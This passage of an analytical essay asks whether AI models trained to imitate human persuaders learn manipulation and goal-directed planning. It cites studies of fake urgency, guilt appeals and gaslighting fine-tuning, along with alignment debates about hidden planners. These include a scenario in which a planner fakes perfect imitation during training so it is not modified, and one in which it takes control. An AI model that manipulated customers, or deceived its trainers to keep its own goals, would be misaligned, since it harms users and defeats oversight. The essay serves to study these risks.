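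Through the same mechanism, an imitator of an honest sales desk can become dishonest. Suppose the price really goes up at midnight on one day in five, and the salespeople always warn customers on those days and only on those days. The midnight warning then appears in 20% of their recorded calls, just as it does in the dishonest desk's. An imitator that can't see the price list or the date gives the warning on 20% of calls every day. In a million calls spread evenly over the week, it gives 200,000 warnings, and 160,000 of them are false.

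Things may get worse as the conversation continues. In the recordings, the counsellor pressed only clients who had relapsed before, so the counsellor's next remark might well be "Remember what happened in March." Once the imitator has pressed a client at random, it is in the kind of conversation that always involved a relapse in its training data, and it may continue as the counsellor did. A client for whom nothing happened in March would then hear a confident helper insist on an event they do not remember. This would feel much like gaslighting, though the counsellor never gaslit anyone. Jones and Bergen define non-strategic deception as causing false beliefs without any sensitivity to rewards or instructions, and they include the fabrications that language models produce when they lack the facts.

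A developer can reduce the problem by giving the imitator what the practitioner knew, such as the client's file or the current price list, both in training and in use. Christiano's game, in which the human looks for ways of doing the task that the machine can copy, suggests that the counsellor could also make the recordings using only information that the imitator will have. Both remedies are limited because a counsellor who has seen a client for two years reacts to things that nobody wrote down, and might counsel less well without them.

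### Manipulation without intent

A defender might reply that a system with no intentions cannot manipulate anyone. An answering machine that plays a dishonest message does not manipulate the caller, although the person who recorded the message may have. On this view, an AI that imitates persuaders does not manipulate people either, because it is a more elaborate answering machine.

Robert Noggle's account of manipulation supports the reply. He argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer means to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the influencer takes to be the right ones. On this account, a new salesperson who tells a customer about the midnight deadline and believes it is real is only mistaken, while a colleague who says the same words knowing the deadline is fake is manipulating the customer. A pure imitator has no opinion about the deadline, so it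 can neither be mistaken about it nor mean to lead the customer away from the truth.

Other philosophers define manipulation more broadly. The title of a 2022 article by Michael Klenk describes online manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". On Klenk's account, manipulators want a certain effect and do not care whether their method shows the other person good reasons for it, but they do not have to want the person to reason badly. A salesperson who says whatever closes the sale is manipulating customers even when the remark happens to be true.

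The carelessness account fits the company much better than it fits the imitator. The imitator would mention the deadline whether or not the price was going up, but Klenk's manipulator also wants an effect, and a system that only reproduces likely remarks does not want anything from the customer. The company wants sales, put the system on the phones, and did not check whether it gives customers good reasons to buy. On this account, the company is manipulating its customers through the imitator, even if nobody there has ever thought about fake deadlines. On Noggle's account, the company is only negligent, unless someone listened to the recordings, recognised the lie and used them anyway.

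A third approach defines deception without referring to mental states. Jones and Bergen describe researchers who count any output as deceptive if it is false or leads people to believe something false. The imitator's deadline is deceptive under this definition. Jones and Bergen point out that the definition doesn't distinguish a system that makes random errors from one that misleads people when it is rewarded or told to. They keep the broad sense of deception and use "strategic deception" for misleading people when rewarded or told to.

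However, selectiveness is hard to interpret in an imitator. If salespeople stop mentioning the deadline to customers who sound suspicious, the imitator will learn to stop too. An observer could easily think the system has its own strategy when it is copying the result of the salespeople's strategy.

The choice of definition changes very little for the customer, who paid because of a false statement and lost the chance to decide on the facts, whatever was happening inside the system. Intent matters more for what happens next, because only a system that pursues the sale as a goal will look for a new tactic once customers stop believing in the deadline. Intent also matters for blame, but it would be strange if a company could avoid responsibility for a lie by having a machine learn it from the staff, and the objection from intent is no reason to accept that. At most, the objection shows that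 "manipulator" may be the wrong word for the imitator itself.

### What persuaders do in recorded conversations

How much manipulation an imitator copies depends on how much its demonstrators used. For *Persuasion for Good* (2019), Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 1,017 online conversations in which one crowd worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. They assigned the roles at random and gave the persuaders tips on strategies, with example sentences. Four research assistants then labelled each sentence in 300 of the conversations.

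The most common of the ten strategies they identified was the credibility appeal, such as citing the charity's record or linking to its website, which appeared in 779 of the 4,313 labelled sentences. Logical appeals accounted for 325 sentences and emotion appeals for 237. Emotion appeals included telling stories and arousing empathy, but also making the other person feel angry or guilty. In another 134 sentences, persuaders used the foot-in-the-door technique, which starts with a small request to make a larger one easier to accept.

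If a model matched these frequencies, about one persuader sentence in 18 would be an emotion appeal, but not all of these appeals would be manipulative. Telling someone that children in Syria live with the daily threat of violence arouses emotion by stating a relevant fact. That sentence has the same label as an attempt to make someone feel guilty, so the labels don't measure how often persuaders manipulate.

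The labels also did not record whether a persuader was honest. In self-modelling, one of the ten strategies, persuaders say that they will donate too. In an example conversation, the persuader says they would have no moral right to give less than the other person if that person gave the full 30 cents. Participants entered their real donations privately afterwards, and 58% of the persuaders gave nothing. Some of those people had presumably promised to donate, but the labels do not distinguish kept promises from broken ones, and the imitation loss would not either. A chatbot with no money would make a false promise whenever it used this strategy.

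The donations also show how imitation differs from training on results. Wang and colleagues found that only one strategy, giving practical information about how to donate, had a statistically significant association with donating across all participants, and that may be because people who already wanted to give asked how. Emotional appeals had almost no association with donations on average, though they seemed to work better on extroverts. Training on donations would do little to encourage a system to use these appeals on everyone, whereas an imitator would keep using them at the recorded rate, including any guilt-tripping that had no effect.

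These persuaders were not experts and had just read a list of tactics, so their conversations partly reflect what the researchers suggested and are weak evidence about what professional fundraisers do. But even in such a benign setting, with a few cents at stake for a children's charity, persuaders tried to arouse guilt and anger often enough for the researchers to include these attempts in their scheme. Conversations with salespeople paid on commission would probably contain more of them.

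Wang and colleagues did not test what a dialogue model would reproduce from this corpus. They trained a program to recognise the strategies, which it did with 74.8% accuracy. It sometimes misclassified foot-in-the-door as a logical appeal, because a sentence like "Even five cents can help save children's life" can be both. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes a chatbot that used the corpus's categories of remark, and *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) surveys later systems. One of these was trained by reinforcement learning, and persuasion was one of five components of its reward, so any guilt-tripping it produced could have come from the reward.

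Researchers could test the copying view directly and inexpensively by training a model on the 1,017 conversations by imitation alone, letting it talk to new participants, and having annotators label its sentences by the same scheme. If the view is right, the model's rates should be close to the human ones.

Data from real sales desks would be even more informative, but some of the sales conversations researchers study are synthetic. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) used 630 conversations generated by a language model. These show how a model writes when asked to simulate covert selling, which may differ a good deal from what salespeople do.

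### Training models on gaslighting

*Can a Large Language Model be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that models learn manipulation from examples. The researchers had ChatGPT write 2,000 conversations in which an assistant, playing a psychologist, undermines a user's confidence. They trained three small chat models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, on 1,752 of these conversations. They made one version of each model by supervised fine-tuning, which is plain imitation, and a second by further training the fine-tuned model to prefer the gaslighting replies to supportive ones.

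Li and colleagues tested the models on the openings of gaslighting conversations that they had kept out of the training data. GPT-4 scored each reply from 0 to 5 on eight measures. Two measured how supportive and empathetic the reply was, and six measured the harm it might do, such as causing self-doubt, self-blame or anxiety. After reversing the harm scores so that higher always meant safer, the researchers found that the overall score had fallen by 29% for Llama 2, 27% for Vicuna and 32% for Mistral. They don't specify whether these averages describe the models that only imitated or those that also had preference training. They report that both methods made the models gaslight and that preference training made it worse, so the effect of imitation alone may be smaller than these figures.

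GPT-4's scoring seems to have been reasonable. Two people independently scored 248 of the replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.61 to 0.81, depending on the person and the measure. These correlations were about as high as those between the two people, or a little higher.

A third group of models provides the most useful comparison for the copying view. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the assistant's lines to be supportive, kept the users' lines, and trained the same three models on the result, again by supervised fine-tuning. These models became safer than the originals. Mistral's score for causing anxiety, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.17. With the same training method and the same users' lines, the models moved in opposite directions depending on what the demonstrator did, as one would expect if imitation passes on whatever is in the examples.

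Other tests would have missed most of the change. The versions of Vicuna trained on gaslighting scored about as well as the original on a standard test of helpfulness. When Li and colleagues asked the models 200 dangerous questions, the gaslighting versions of Mistral were less willing to answer than the original. A filter for toxic language flagged only five replies from the version of Vicuna that had received both kinds of training, compared with four from the original. Gaslighting does not need rude words, so a company that checked its imitator only for toxicity and dangerous advice could easily deploy a model that gaslights customers.

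Some of the copying happened without extra training. The original Vicuna and Mistral gave worse replies the longer the gaslighting had gone on earlier in the conversation. As with the pushy opening at the sales desk, a language model predicts what comes next from the conversation so far, so an assistant that has already been undermining someone is likely to continue.

The experiment differs from the practitioner's case in two ways. A machine wrote the demonstrations, so they may be more uniform and more blatant than anything a human counsellor would say, and therefore easier to learn. Every training conversation also contained gaslighting, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would gaslight 20% of the time if 20% of its training conversations contained gaslighting. Because the test conversations came from the same collection and already contained gaslighting, it is also unclear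 how often the trained models would start gaslighting in response to an ordinary request, such as help with a spreadsheet. Repeating the training with 5%, 20% and 50% of the conversations manipulative, and testing on ordinary requests, would answer both questions.

### Manipulation by current models

Several groups have measured manipulation in models that companies had already finished training. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write conversations in which a chatbot advises a user on a purchase, a personal decision, a referendum or a controversial claim. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a particular manipulative tactic, to be persuasive, or simply to be helpful. Seven annotators judged the conversations.

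| Instruction to the chatbot | Conversations judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| Use a named manipulative tactic | 84% |
| Be persuasive | 75% |
| Be helpful | 10% |

The 75% figure is striking because those instructions never mentioned manipulation, and it fits the copying view well. In the text models learn from, people trying hard to persuade someone often use fear and guilt. A model told to persuade will therefore tend to do the same, while a model told to help will draw on different parts of that text.

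There are three reasons to be careful with the number. Each model wrote both sides of the conversation, so it could write a user who was easy to manipulate. Annotators found gaslighting, the most common tactic, in 56% of the persuasive conversations, but they agreed less about it than about any other tactic. All three models also had later training that rewards replies people like, which could itself have taught them to manipulate people's feelings.

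Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 scenarios of four turns each. GPT-4o played the user and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Yue and colleagues gave every tested model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it not to mention the goal, so these scores do not describe what the models do without such prompting. They also told the judge to count even slight steering, such as one unnecessary sentence of sympathy, if the model had planned it. The judge's totals correlated with human ones at only 0.46 after the researchers adjusted for differences in how strictly people scored. The benchmark is better for comparing models under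 pressure than for estimating how much they manipulate ordinary users.

Two of its results suggest that later training had changed what the models learned from human text. Across 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model stubbornly defending an error that the user had pointed out, or flatly denying something the user had experienced. People often do both, so a pure imitator of human conversation should occasionally do both too. Yue and colleagues think that safety training probably penalised such obvious behaviour, though it may also have had few chances to appear in four turns with a simulated user. GPT-5.4 had one of the highest general capability ratings in the group but was not among the four high-scoring models, and changing its hidden goal made almost no difference to how well the user resisted. The researchers suggest that its later training, safety constraints or objectives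 may be responsible.

False urgency, the sales desk's tactic, averaged less than 1 point out of 10 in *CogManip*. This is not evidence against frequency matching, because nobody knows how often false urgency appeared in the relevant training text, and later training may have reduced its use.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports how companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, replied when users said goodbye. Across five apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, for example by pressing the user to answer or playing on the fear of missing out. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, and a sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. The models could have learned these replies from the many reluctant goodbyes in human conversation. But companies that earn more when users stay longer also have reasons to encourage such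 replies, through instructions to the model or training on how long users stay. Either could explain the differences between apps.

All these measurements were made on models that had already gone through several stages. A typical chat model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, then imitates chosen examples of good replies, then trains on ratings or other rewards, and finally receives instructions from whoever deploys it. Manipulation could enter at any of these stages, and a later stage could suppress what an earlier one taught. A model's score, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether imitation taught it to manipulate. To separate the effects of the stages, researchers would have to test the same model after each one, with the same instructions and users, and know how much manipulation its demonstrations contained.

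## The view that an accurate imitator of a goal-directed persuader becomes goal-directed

A model can learn to mention the midnight deadline because salespeople mentioned it on recorded calls. But salespeople also answer objections they have never heard before, by thinking about what might still lead to a sale. Critics who hold this view argue that a model can predict those answers only by reasoning the same way, so a model that accurately imitates someone pursuing a sale must also be pursuing the sale.

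### An objection that nobody recorded

Suppose a customer raises an objection that appears in no recorded call: "It would be for my mother, but she's moving to Portugal in May." One salesperson might offer a plan that ends in April, another might ask whether the mother will keep an address in the country, and a third might suggest putting the contract in the customer's own name. The replies share almost no words, but all three salespeople are trying to remove the customer's reason for not buying.

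Suppose half the salespeople would offer the plan that ends in April. A model that works out which replies could still lead to a sale might give this offer a probability of 0.5, for an imitation loss of 0.69. A model that has learned only the usual remarks and their frequencies might give it 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. The difference matters little on one call, but it adds up over thousands of objections that each occur only once. A large model could memorise the recorded answers, but a general method of finding replies that help make the sale probably takes less capacity to store, and it also works on new objections.

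Salespeople pick remarks that they expect to lead to a sale, so the critics argue that an imitator can accurately predict those remarks in a new situation only if it somehow computes what would lead to a sale there. On their view, once the company has the imitator say whatever it predicts, the imitator chooses remarks by their expected effect on the sale and switches to others when the customer's situation changes, although its training score never measured sales.

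The writer Wei Dai made this argument to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had suggested imitation learning as a way to build an agent that isn't goal-directed. Dai said that if the demonstrator is goal-directed, an imitator that works outside its training distribution seemingly has to perform the same sort of computations. Dai could not see how else it would predict what the demonstrator does in a novel situation. An imitator that failed in novel situations would be more like a tool than an agent, and it would also be bad at selling.

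The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model that predicts accurately must compute what serves the sale. The model might instead have learned a rule such as "when the customer mentions a date, offer something that ends before it", which handles the move to Portugal without computing anything about the sale. Thousands of such rules could predict salespeople quite well. Shah thought that the reinforcement learners of the time worked much like this, repeating behaviour that had succeeded before instead of searching for the best action. Experiments on imitators of planners provide direct evidence on whether imitators do more than this.

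Shah's main reply was that an imitator of humans is only as goal-directed as humans are, and humans are not entirely goal-directed. Salespeople get bored, forget to follow up, and sometimes like a customer enough to talk them out of a bad purchase. An accurate imitator will do these things too. Another participant added that greater ability helps a human reach their own aims, but only makes an imitator better at reproducing the human as they were.

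*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats as the basic problem with imitation learning that there is no reason to expect a model to become more capable than the humans it imitates. This limit protects customers. The paper suggests getting past it by having a model predict humans in general instead of copying particular ones. Under some conditions, such a model might predict people more capable than any it had seen. A company that asked its model for a transcript of the best salesperson of the next century would be trying to get past the limit in this way, and its customers would lose some of that protection.

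### A planner with its limits missing

An imitator might also learn to plan but get the planning slightly wrong, a worry David Krueger raised in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations and is trained to imitate those decisions should learn a good approximation of the planning behind them. The approximation probably won't be exact, so the model might contain a planner whose aims differ from the human's. Such a planner could seek power or resources because they help with almost any aim. In Krueger's example, a human plans only a certain number of steps ahead, or stops wanting more of something past a certain amount, and an AI learns the same planning without either limit.

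An imitator could learn a persuader's goal without learning its limit. Suppose a salesperson's bonus stops growing at ten sales a day, so they care about $\min(n, 10)$, where $n$ is the number of sales. If nobody in the recordings came close to ten, then caring about $\min(n, 10)$ and caring about $n$ lead to the same remarks on every recorded call. The imitation loss is therefore the same for both goals, and $n$ is simpler. An imitator that learned $n$ and makes 10,000 calls a day would keep trying to sell more, however many sales it had already made.

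The recordings might similarly fail to reveal salespeople's time horizon. Salespeople seldom stay in a job for decades, so none of them spends ten years befriending a customer to sell them something at the end. The recordings would contain no such scheme whether salespeople reject it or never look that far ahead.

Recorded calls don't show why salespeople stop at a refusal, though stopping looks like a much safer habit because it occurs on these calls every day. When a customer says "No, and please don't call again" and the salesperson says goodbye, the salesperson may respect the customer's decision, be following a company rule, or have better uses for the time. If each further attempt on this customer has a 2% chance of success and a new call has a 14% chance, even a salesperson who cares only about sales will hang up and dial the next number.

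An imitator that learned this last reason and applied it to its own circumstances would keep pressing customers after the salesperson would have stopped. It can hold any number of conversations at once, so pressing one customer doesn't take time away from calling another. If each further attempt has a 2% chance of success, ten more have an 18% chance of producing a sale, and the customer would have to refuse up to ten more times. This could happen even if the imitator had learned the salesperson's planning perfectly and had no unbounded horizon, because the salesperson's limit came from the length of the working day.

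The learned goal can also be wrong. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that tries to imitate humans one step at a time, sees somebody buy paperclips, concludes that humans tend to acquire paperclips, and starts turning the universe into paperclips. The agent can make this mistake even if it has no interest in later rewards, because it has misunderstood what it is supposed to imitate. In sales, a milder version of the mistake would be for an imitator to hear salespeople recommend the expensive plan to large families and conclude that they recommend it to everyone.

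Krueger offered three counter-arguments to the original worry but was quite uncertain how much it matters. First, the human may know things the model doesn't, in which case the model's best solution may look very different from the human's. Second, the mistakes the model makes in copying the human may be fairly harmless. Third, developers may be able to restrict the kind of model they train so that it cannot learn to plan.

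The first counter-argument applies better to the counsellor than to the salesperson. An imitator that can't see a client's history learns to press 9% of clients more or less at random, which isn't really planning. But a salesperson improvising an answer about Portugal works mostly from what the customer has just said, and the imitator has that too. Preventing planning altogether seems difficult in a large language model, because predicting ordinary text often involves predicting people with plans. The second counter-argument depends on which mistake the model makes, since missing the point at which to stop is harmful in a way that misjudging the length of the small talk isn't.

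### Approval scores and planning

Krueger's worry is about what a model may happen to learn. Richard Ngo gave a more formal reason to doubt that scoring each action separately keeps a system from planning ahead. Take any myopic training scheme, with a score $M(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Ngo pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same best actions if its reward is

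$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows the action, and $a'$ is any action the system could take there, so the last term uses the highest score available at the next step. $R$ is the reward for this step, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, as before.

The formula comes from the definition of the optimal Q-function, which gives the total reward a system can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation and acts optimally afterwards. This total equals the reward for the current step plus $\gamma$ times the best total available from the next situation. Ngo wrote $M$ in place of $Q$ and rearranged the equation to solve for $R$.

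Suppose an overseer scores the remarks on a short call, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Asking about the customer's needs gets 0.36, and the best reply after that, an offer, gets 0.40. Talking about the weather gets 0.18, and the best offer after that gets 0.20. The formula gives the opening remarks rewards of $0.36 - 0.9 \times 0.40 = 0$ and $0.18 - 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0$, because the overseer scored each one entirely on a forecast of the offer that would follow. The offers keep their full scores because the call ends after them. A reinforcement learner that looks ahead will therefore value the question at 0.36 and the small talk at 0.18, as the overseer did.

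Ngo concluded that planning helps in both kinds of training. It helps the reinforcement learner find situations with high rewards, and it helps the myopically trained system work out which actions the overseer will score highly, because the overseer was thinking about the same later situations.

Ngo counted imitation as myopic training in which the system is scored on how far its behaviour diverges from the demonstrator's. If $M(s,a)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$, the highest-scoring action is always the demonstrator's most likely one. The equivalence therefore describes an imitator at temperature zero better than one that matches the demonstrator's frequencies. But the main point still holds, because a salesperson's choice of remark depends on a forecast of the rest of the call, just as the overseer's score did.

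Ngo noted that the formula holds only if the system can't influence its own training. Another participant objected that the formula alone proves too much, because it supplies a matching reward for every scoring rule, even one that gives each action a random score, and nobody would conclude that a system choosing at random is trying to gain power. The formula therefore proves only that myopic training is compatible with planning, not that it produces planning. Shah agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce short-sighted reasoning, but still thought such training useful, because small errors in a reward can favour disastrous behaviour, while small errors in an overseer's approval of single actions seldom do.

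### Imitating an agent that looks ahead

Q-learning is a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a system estimates the Q-function from experience and takes the action with the highest value. It is not myopic. One researcher in the discussion also objected that a system trained myopically to imitate a Q-learning system does not differ significantly from Q-learning, so calling it myopic is misleading. By the same reasoning, an accurate imitator of a salesperson who plans ten remarks ahead also plans ten remarks ahead, whatever its training score measured.

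Hubinger, who had offered imitation as the counterexample to Ngo, agreed that training a system myopically on a Q-function is no different from Q-learning. But he thought that a system which internally imitates a Q-learner still differs from one which internally pursues the reward. If the Q-learner has a strange habit, the imitator will have it too, whereas a system optimising the reward directly will not.

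This difference matters more in persuasion than the example suggests. Suppose a salesperson never mentions the price in the first three minutes, out of superstition, and never uses the fake deadline on anyone who sounds elderly, out of scruple. Both habits reduce sales, so a system that pursues sales will drop them, but an accurate imitator will keep them. The effect on sales doesn't distinguish the scruple from the superstition, so an imitator faithful enough to preserve one should preserve the other. For the customer, this is probably the best argument for copying a goal-directed person instead of training a system on the same goal.

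Somebody asked Hubinger what in myopic training would favour a model that reasons about how the demonstrator would pursue a goal over a model that simply pursues the goal itself. On recorded calls where a salesperson does whatever sells best, the two models produce the same output and get the same loss. Training can separate them only on calls where the salesperson's scruples rule out what would sell best. If those scruples concern elderly customers and none appear in the recordings, training can't distinguish this salesperson from an unscrupulous one.

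In a later discussion, Hubinger argued that a model known only to behave like a person has probably acquired some other objective that happens to produce similar behaviour, and that such a model is not safe to build on. Hubinger hoped instead for a model whose internal aim really is to imitate something safe. The defence based on quirks therefore describes a kind of system that developers might try to build, but it does not establish whether supervised fine-tuning on sales calls would produce one.

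### Can an imitator tell human plans from optimal ones?

Cohen and Hutter think Krueger's worry is mistaken. As they describe it, the worry is that an imitator may settle on "accomplish X optimally" because it is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", and then pursue X by taking control of everything. They answer that a system clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to notice that humans don't plan like that.

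A few recorded conversations could be enough to distinguish a model that plans like a salesperson from one that pursues sales without limit. Suppose that when a customer refuses firmly, the first model gives "goodbye" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.01. Each recorded goodbye then favours the first model by a factor of 90. Even if the second model starts out $2^{50}$ (about a thousand trillion) times more probable because it is much simpler, the first is more probable after eight such goodbyes.

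Cohen and Hutter also consider the possibility that humans happen to act optimally in a few kinds of situation. An imitator could in principle learn to plan optimally in those situations and like a human everywhere else, but a learner that favours simplicity should avoid such a cumbersome explanation of its data. This reply wouldn't apply to a dataset containing only optimal actions, but they doubt that anybody could assemble one, since humans can't generally recognise optimal actions. They suspect that Krueger's argument mixes two ideas of competence. The training data resembles careful, sensible human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, rather than seizing the world's resources to make sure the paper is good.

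Cohen and Hutter argue that training selects an explanation for how well it fits the data, not for how well similar explanations fit. Even if a small change inside the network would turn one of the two explanations into the other, an advanced learner will probably make that change if it improves the fit.

These replies work well for limits that the recordings display, such as saying goodbye after a refusal. They work less well for the ten-sale bonus, where every recorded call fits both explanations. A defender could answer that a language model was also trained on a great deal of text about people who relax once they have met a quota, so it may fill in the missing limit correctly. That seems plausible for a familiar limit like a quota. It is less reassuring for limits that all humans have always had, such as being able to talk to only one customer at a time, because very little text describes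 a salesperson without that limit.

### Planners that appear during training

Krueger later discussed nearly the same reply and called it a very good argument, but was unsure how decisive it was. Krueger doubted that neural networks learn by weighing a list of explanations. They may instead learn through sudden insights, memorising exceptions in between. A network might then discover planning in general first, and only later discover planning with human limits and shortcuts. The period between the two discoveries would be dangerous.

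Commenters under *Just Imitate Humans?* suggest that such a planner may plan well for the wrong ends if it has little data, because recognising that people have goals takes little, while learning everything they care about takes a great deal. Further training could correct its values, but it could also improve its reasoning, so that it predicts humans better while its own values stay strange. One commenter thinks the second outcome is more likely.

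The dangerous period in training is less of a concern when a sales model learns from fixed recordings, because the model doesn't speak to customers during training. It becomes a problem if the company stops training too early or has too few recordings to get the model past that period. A few thousand calls might be enough to teach a model that salespeople want sales, but not which tactics each of them refuses to use.

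The other possibility is that the planner preserves itself. In a scenario that Hubinger and others developed, a planner inside the network realises that it is in training, imitates humans perfectly so that training does not change it, and pursues its own goal once the company starts using it. Cohen and Hutter doubt this for two reasons. First, the planner would exist only because it helps to predict human actions, so it would not need to believe that the world continues after the prediction. Second, during training it would only approve the output of another part of the network, which does the imitating. A component that approves everything could do the same, so training should replace the planner with something simpler. They are cautious about the second reason because it depends on how the network is built.

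Yudkowsky argued earlier that a good predictor may contain a part that decides what to pay attention to, and that this part might try to take control of the world in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter give a similar answer here, that everything this part has ever affected lies inside the computation, so the simplest account of its actions involves only effects inside the computation. These arguments are about a system acquiring a goal that its demonstrators never had. No such argument is needed to explain how an imitator could acquire the goal of making a sale, because the demonstrators had that goal.

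### When the simulated plan reaches the customer

Yudkowsky made the critics' case briefly in 2023, arguing that if a system can simulate a human working out how to achieve a goal, then the ability to work out how to achieve goals exists somewhere inside the system. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the rest of the argument as a claim that the part of the system with this ability would discover the advantages of controlling humans and start trying to control them.

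They have two answers. The first is that simulating humans requires human planning, which is fairly good but a bit lazy, rather than planning that uses every resource within reach. The second, which they consider more basic, is that a planning component used to simulate humans would not carry out its own plans. A planning component takes a goal, a list of available actions and an account of what those actions do, and it returns a plan. If it plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, it returns a list of keystrokes, but no computer gets built unless something sends the emails and moves the money. The component could act by itself only if its available actions were to write values into the machine's own memory, and simulating a human never requires it to plan with such actions.

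This is a good reply to the idea that a component might escape and pursue its own ends. It is much less reassuring for the customer, because a persuader's plan consists of remarks, which are what the imitator outputs. Suppose the simulated salesperson plans to ask about the customer's children and then mention a recent house fire. The imitator predicts the question about the children and asks it. After the customer answers, the imitator predicts the salesperson's next remark and brings up the fire. Because the company has connected the simulation's output to a telephone, simulating the plan also carries it out.

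Cohen and Hutter's subject is human extinction, so they don't deny any of this, and their replies don't rule out human-level pursuit of a sale. An imitator that plans like a good salesperson will find an answer to the move to Portugal and try a second approach if the first fails. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators will plan like humans even supports the critics here, because human salespeople plan.

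The case that the model would pursue a goal without limit is much weaker. A critic would have to name a limit that the recordings don't show, explain why the model wouldn't infer it from what else it has learned about people, and show that the system has the means to exceed it. The salesperson's limited time meets the first condition and perhaps the third. The second depends on whether the model predicts what a human salesperson would do or what one who could make a thousand calls at once would do.

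People also pursue goals over months. A salesperson whose deadline tactic stops working will try others, notice which ones succeed, and gradually change how they sell. In the discussion below *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI* (2026), its author argues that language models imitate "Joe today" well, and can also imitate Joe after a month of study, but do not learn the process by which Joe changed in a form that carries over to new subjects. If so, an imitator might pursue each sale skilfully but keep using tactics that customers have learned to see through.

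A commenter objected that humans do learn, so a model that fails to learn as they do is a poor imitation. The author replied that learning without limit needs a standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. The author thought any standard that works would amount to an objective, and that the original imitation of humans would matter less the longer the learning went on. Another participant thought it more likely than not that developers could train a good character that would survive later learning. If the company updates its sales imitator every month by keeping whatever sold best, the system does adapt, but the company has added outcome optimisation.

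Most developers add some training on rewards. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the leading language models as reinforcement learners that developers hold close to a purely predictive model by penalising departures from it. They conclude that this penalty does not reliably keep an advanced system to behaviour its designers would trust. One weakness is that the penalty for an odd action is large only where the predictive model gives a few actions most of the probability. In an unfamiliar situation, the model spreads its probability over many actions, so an odd action incurs little penalty. A system rewarded for sales could gain by steering calls into such situations. Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitators therefore doesn't automatically apply to a system that began as an imitator and then learned from rewards.

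### Having a goal, simulating one and acting as if one had it

"The imitator pursues the sale" can mean several things. An imitator acts as if it had the goal when it has learned remarks that usually serve a sale but does not work out what would serve it. It simulates someone who has the goal when it works out what a salesperson would do, including what the salesperson would think of to save the sale. It has the goal itself when it chooses remarks for their effect on the sale, whether or not a salesperson would choose them. On an ordinary call, all three could produce the same words. Less ordinary situations separate them:

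| Situation | Acts as if it had the goal | Simulates someone who has it | Has the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer raises an unrecorded objection | Falls back on a familiar remark | Gives an answer a salesperson might think of | Gives the answer most likely to close the sale |
| The customer mentions a recent death, and recorded salespeople always stopped there | Stops, if the wording is familiar | Stops | Continues, if continuing pays |
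| The call turns into a complaint about an old bill | Follows whatever usually came next | Talks like someone handling complaints | Looks for a way back to the sale |
| The company connects it to the customer's private messages | Has no remark that uses them | Uses them if it expects a salesperson would | Uses them if they help |

A real system could fall between these columns, or belong in different ones on different calls.

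Shah's further test was whether an assistant helping someone pursue one goal switches when that person turns to another. If it does, Shah would say that it was directed at whatever the person wanted, not at the first goal, and would expect it to be less likely to seek resources or resist interference for its own purposes. In reply to a participant, Shah clarified that this meant the network together with continued training, not the trained network alone, and agreed that a network trained once, on somebody pursuing the first goal, would probably keep pursuing it after the person had moved on. For example, if a company trains an imitator once, on last year's sales calls, and now wants its staff to talk customers out of plans they don't need, the imitator will go on selling until somebody retrains it or instructs it differently.

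Shah also described what an imitator should do with something new, such as the private messages in the last row. An imitator that can estimate its own uncertainty would use them if it was confident that the human would, and would otherwise try to find out whether the human would. But Shah did not expect the usual methods to produce this behavior. An imitator trained with those methods extrapolates, and might use a new resource, leave it alone or destroy it.

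A customer notices the difference between "acting as if" and simulating when they say something unusual. If they say they are moving to Portugal and the system replies with the standard line about family discounts, they can easily get rid of it. A system that simulates a salesperson can answer that excuse and the next one. It then makes little difference to the customer whether the system has the goal or only simulates someone who does, because the pressure on them is the same.

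Whether a system simulates a salesperson's goal or has that goal itself matters when a human salesperson would have held back. Scruples, tiredness and embarrassment protect customers from human salespeople. A good simulation includes them, but a system that has the goal might not. The difference also matters when someone tries to change what the system is doing. A few words in the company's instructions may be enough to make a simulator play a different person, while a system that has the goal would have a reason to keep selling in the new role.

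A customer could rarely tell from one call which kind of system they were dealing with. If they asked, "Honestly, do I need this?", both systems might say yes. But if a thousand people who don't need the product asked, the system with the goal would say yes to all of them, as long as that answer sold best, while the simulator would say yes about as often as the salespeople did.

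## Whether imitators of planners learn to plan

An imitator that answers a new objection well may have worked out what could still lead to a sale, or it may have applied one of thousands of learned rules. Both methods would produce the same words on an ordinary call, so telling them apart requires testing the imitator in unusual situations or examining its internals.

### Blocked routes and changed goals

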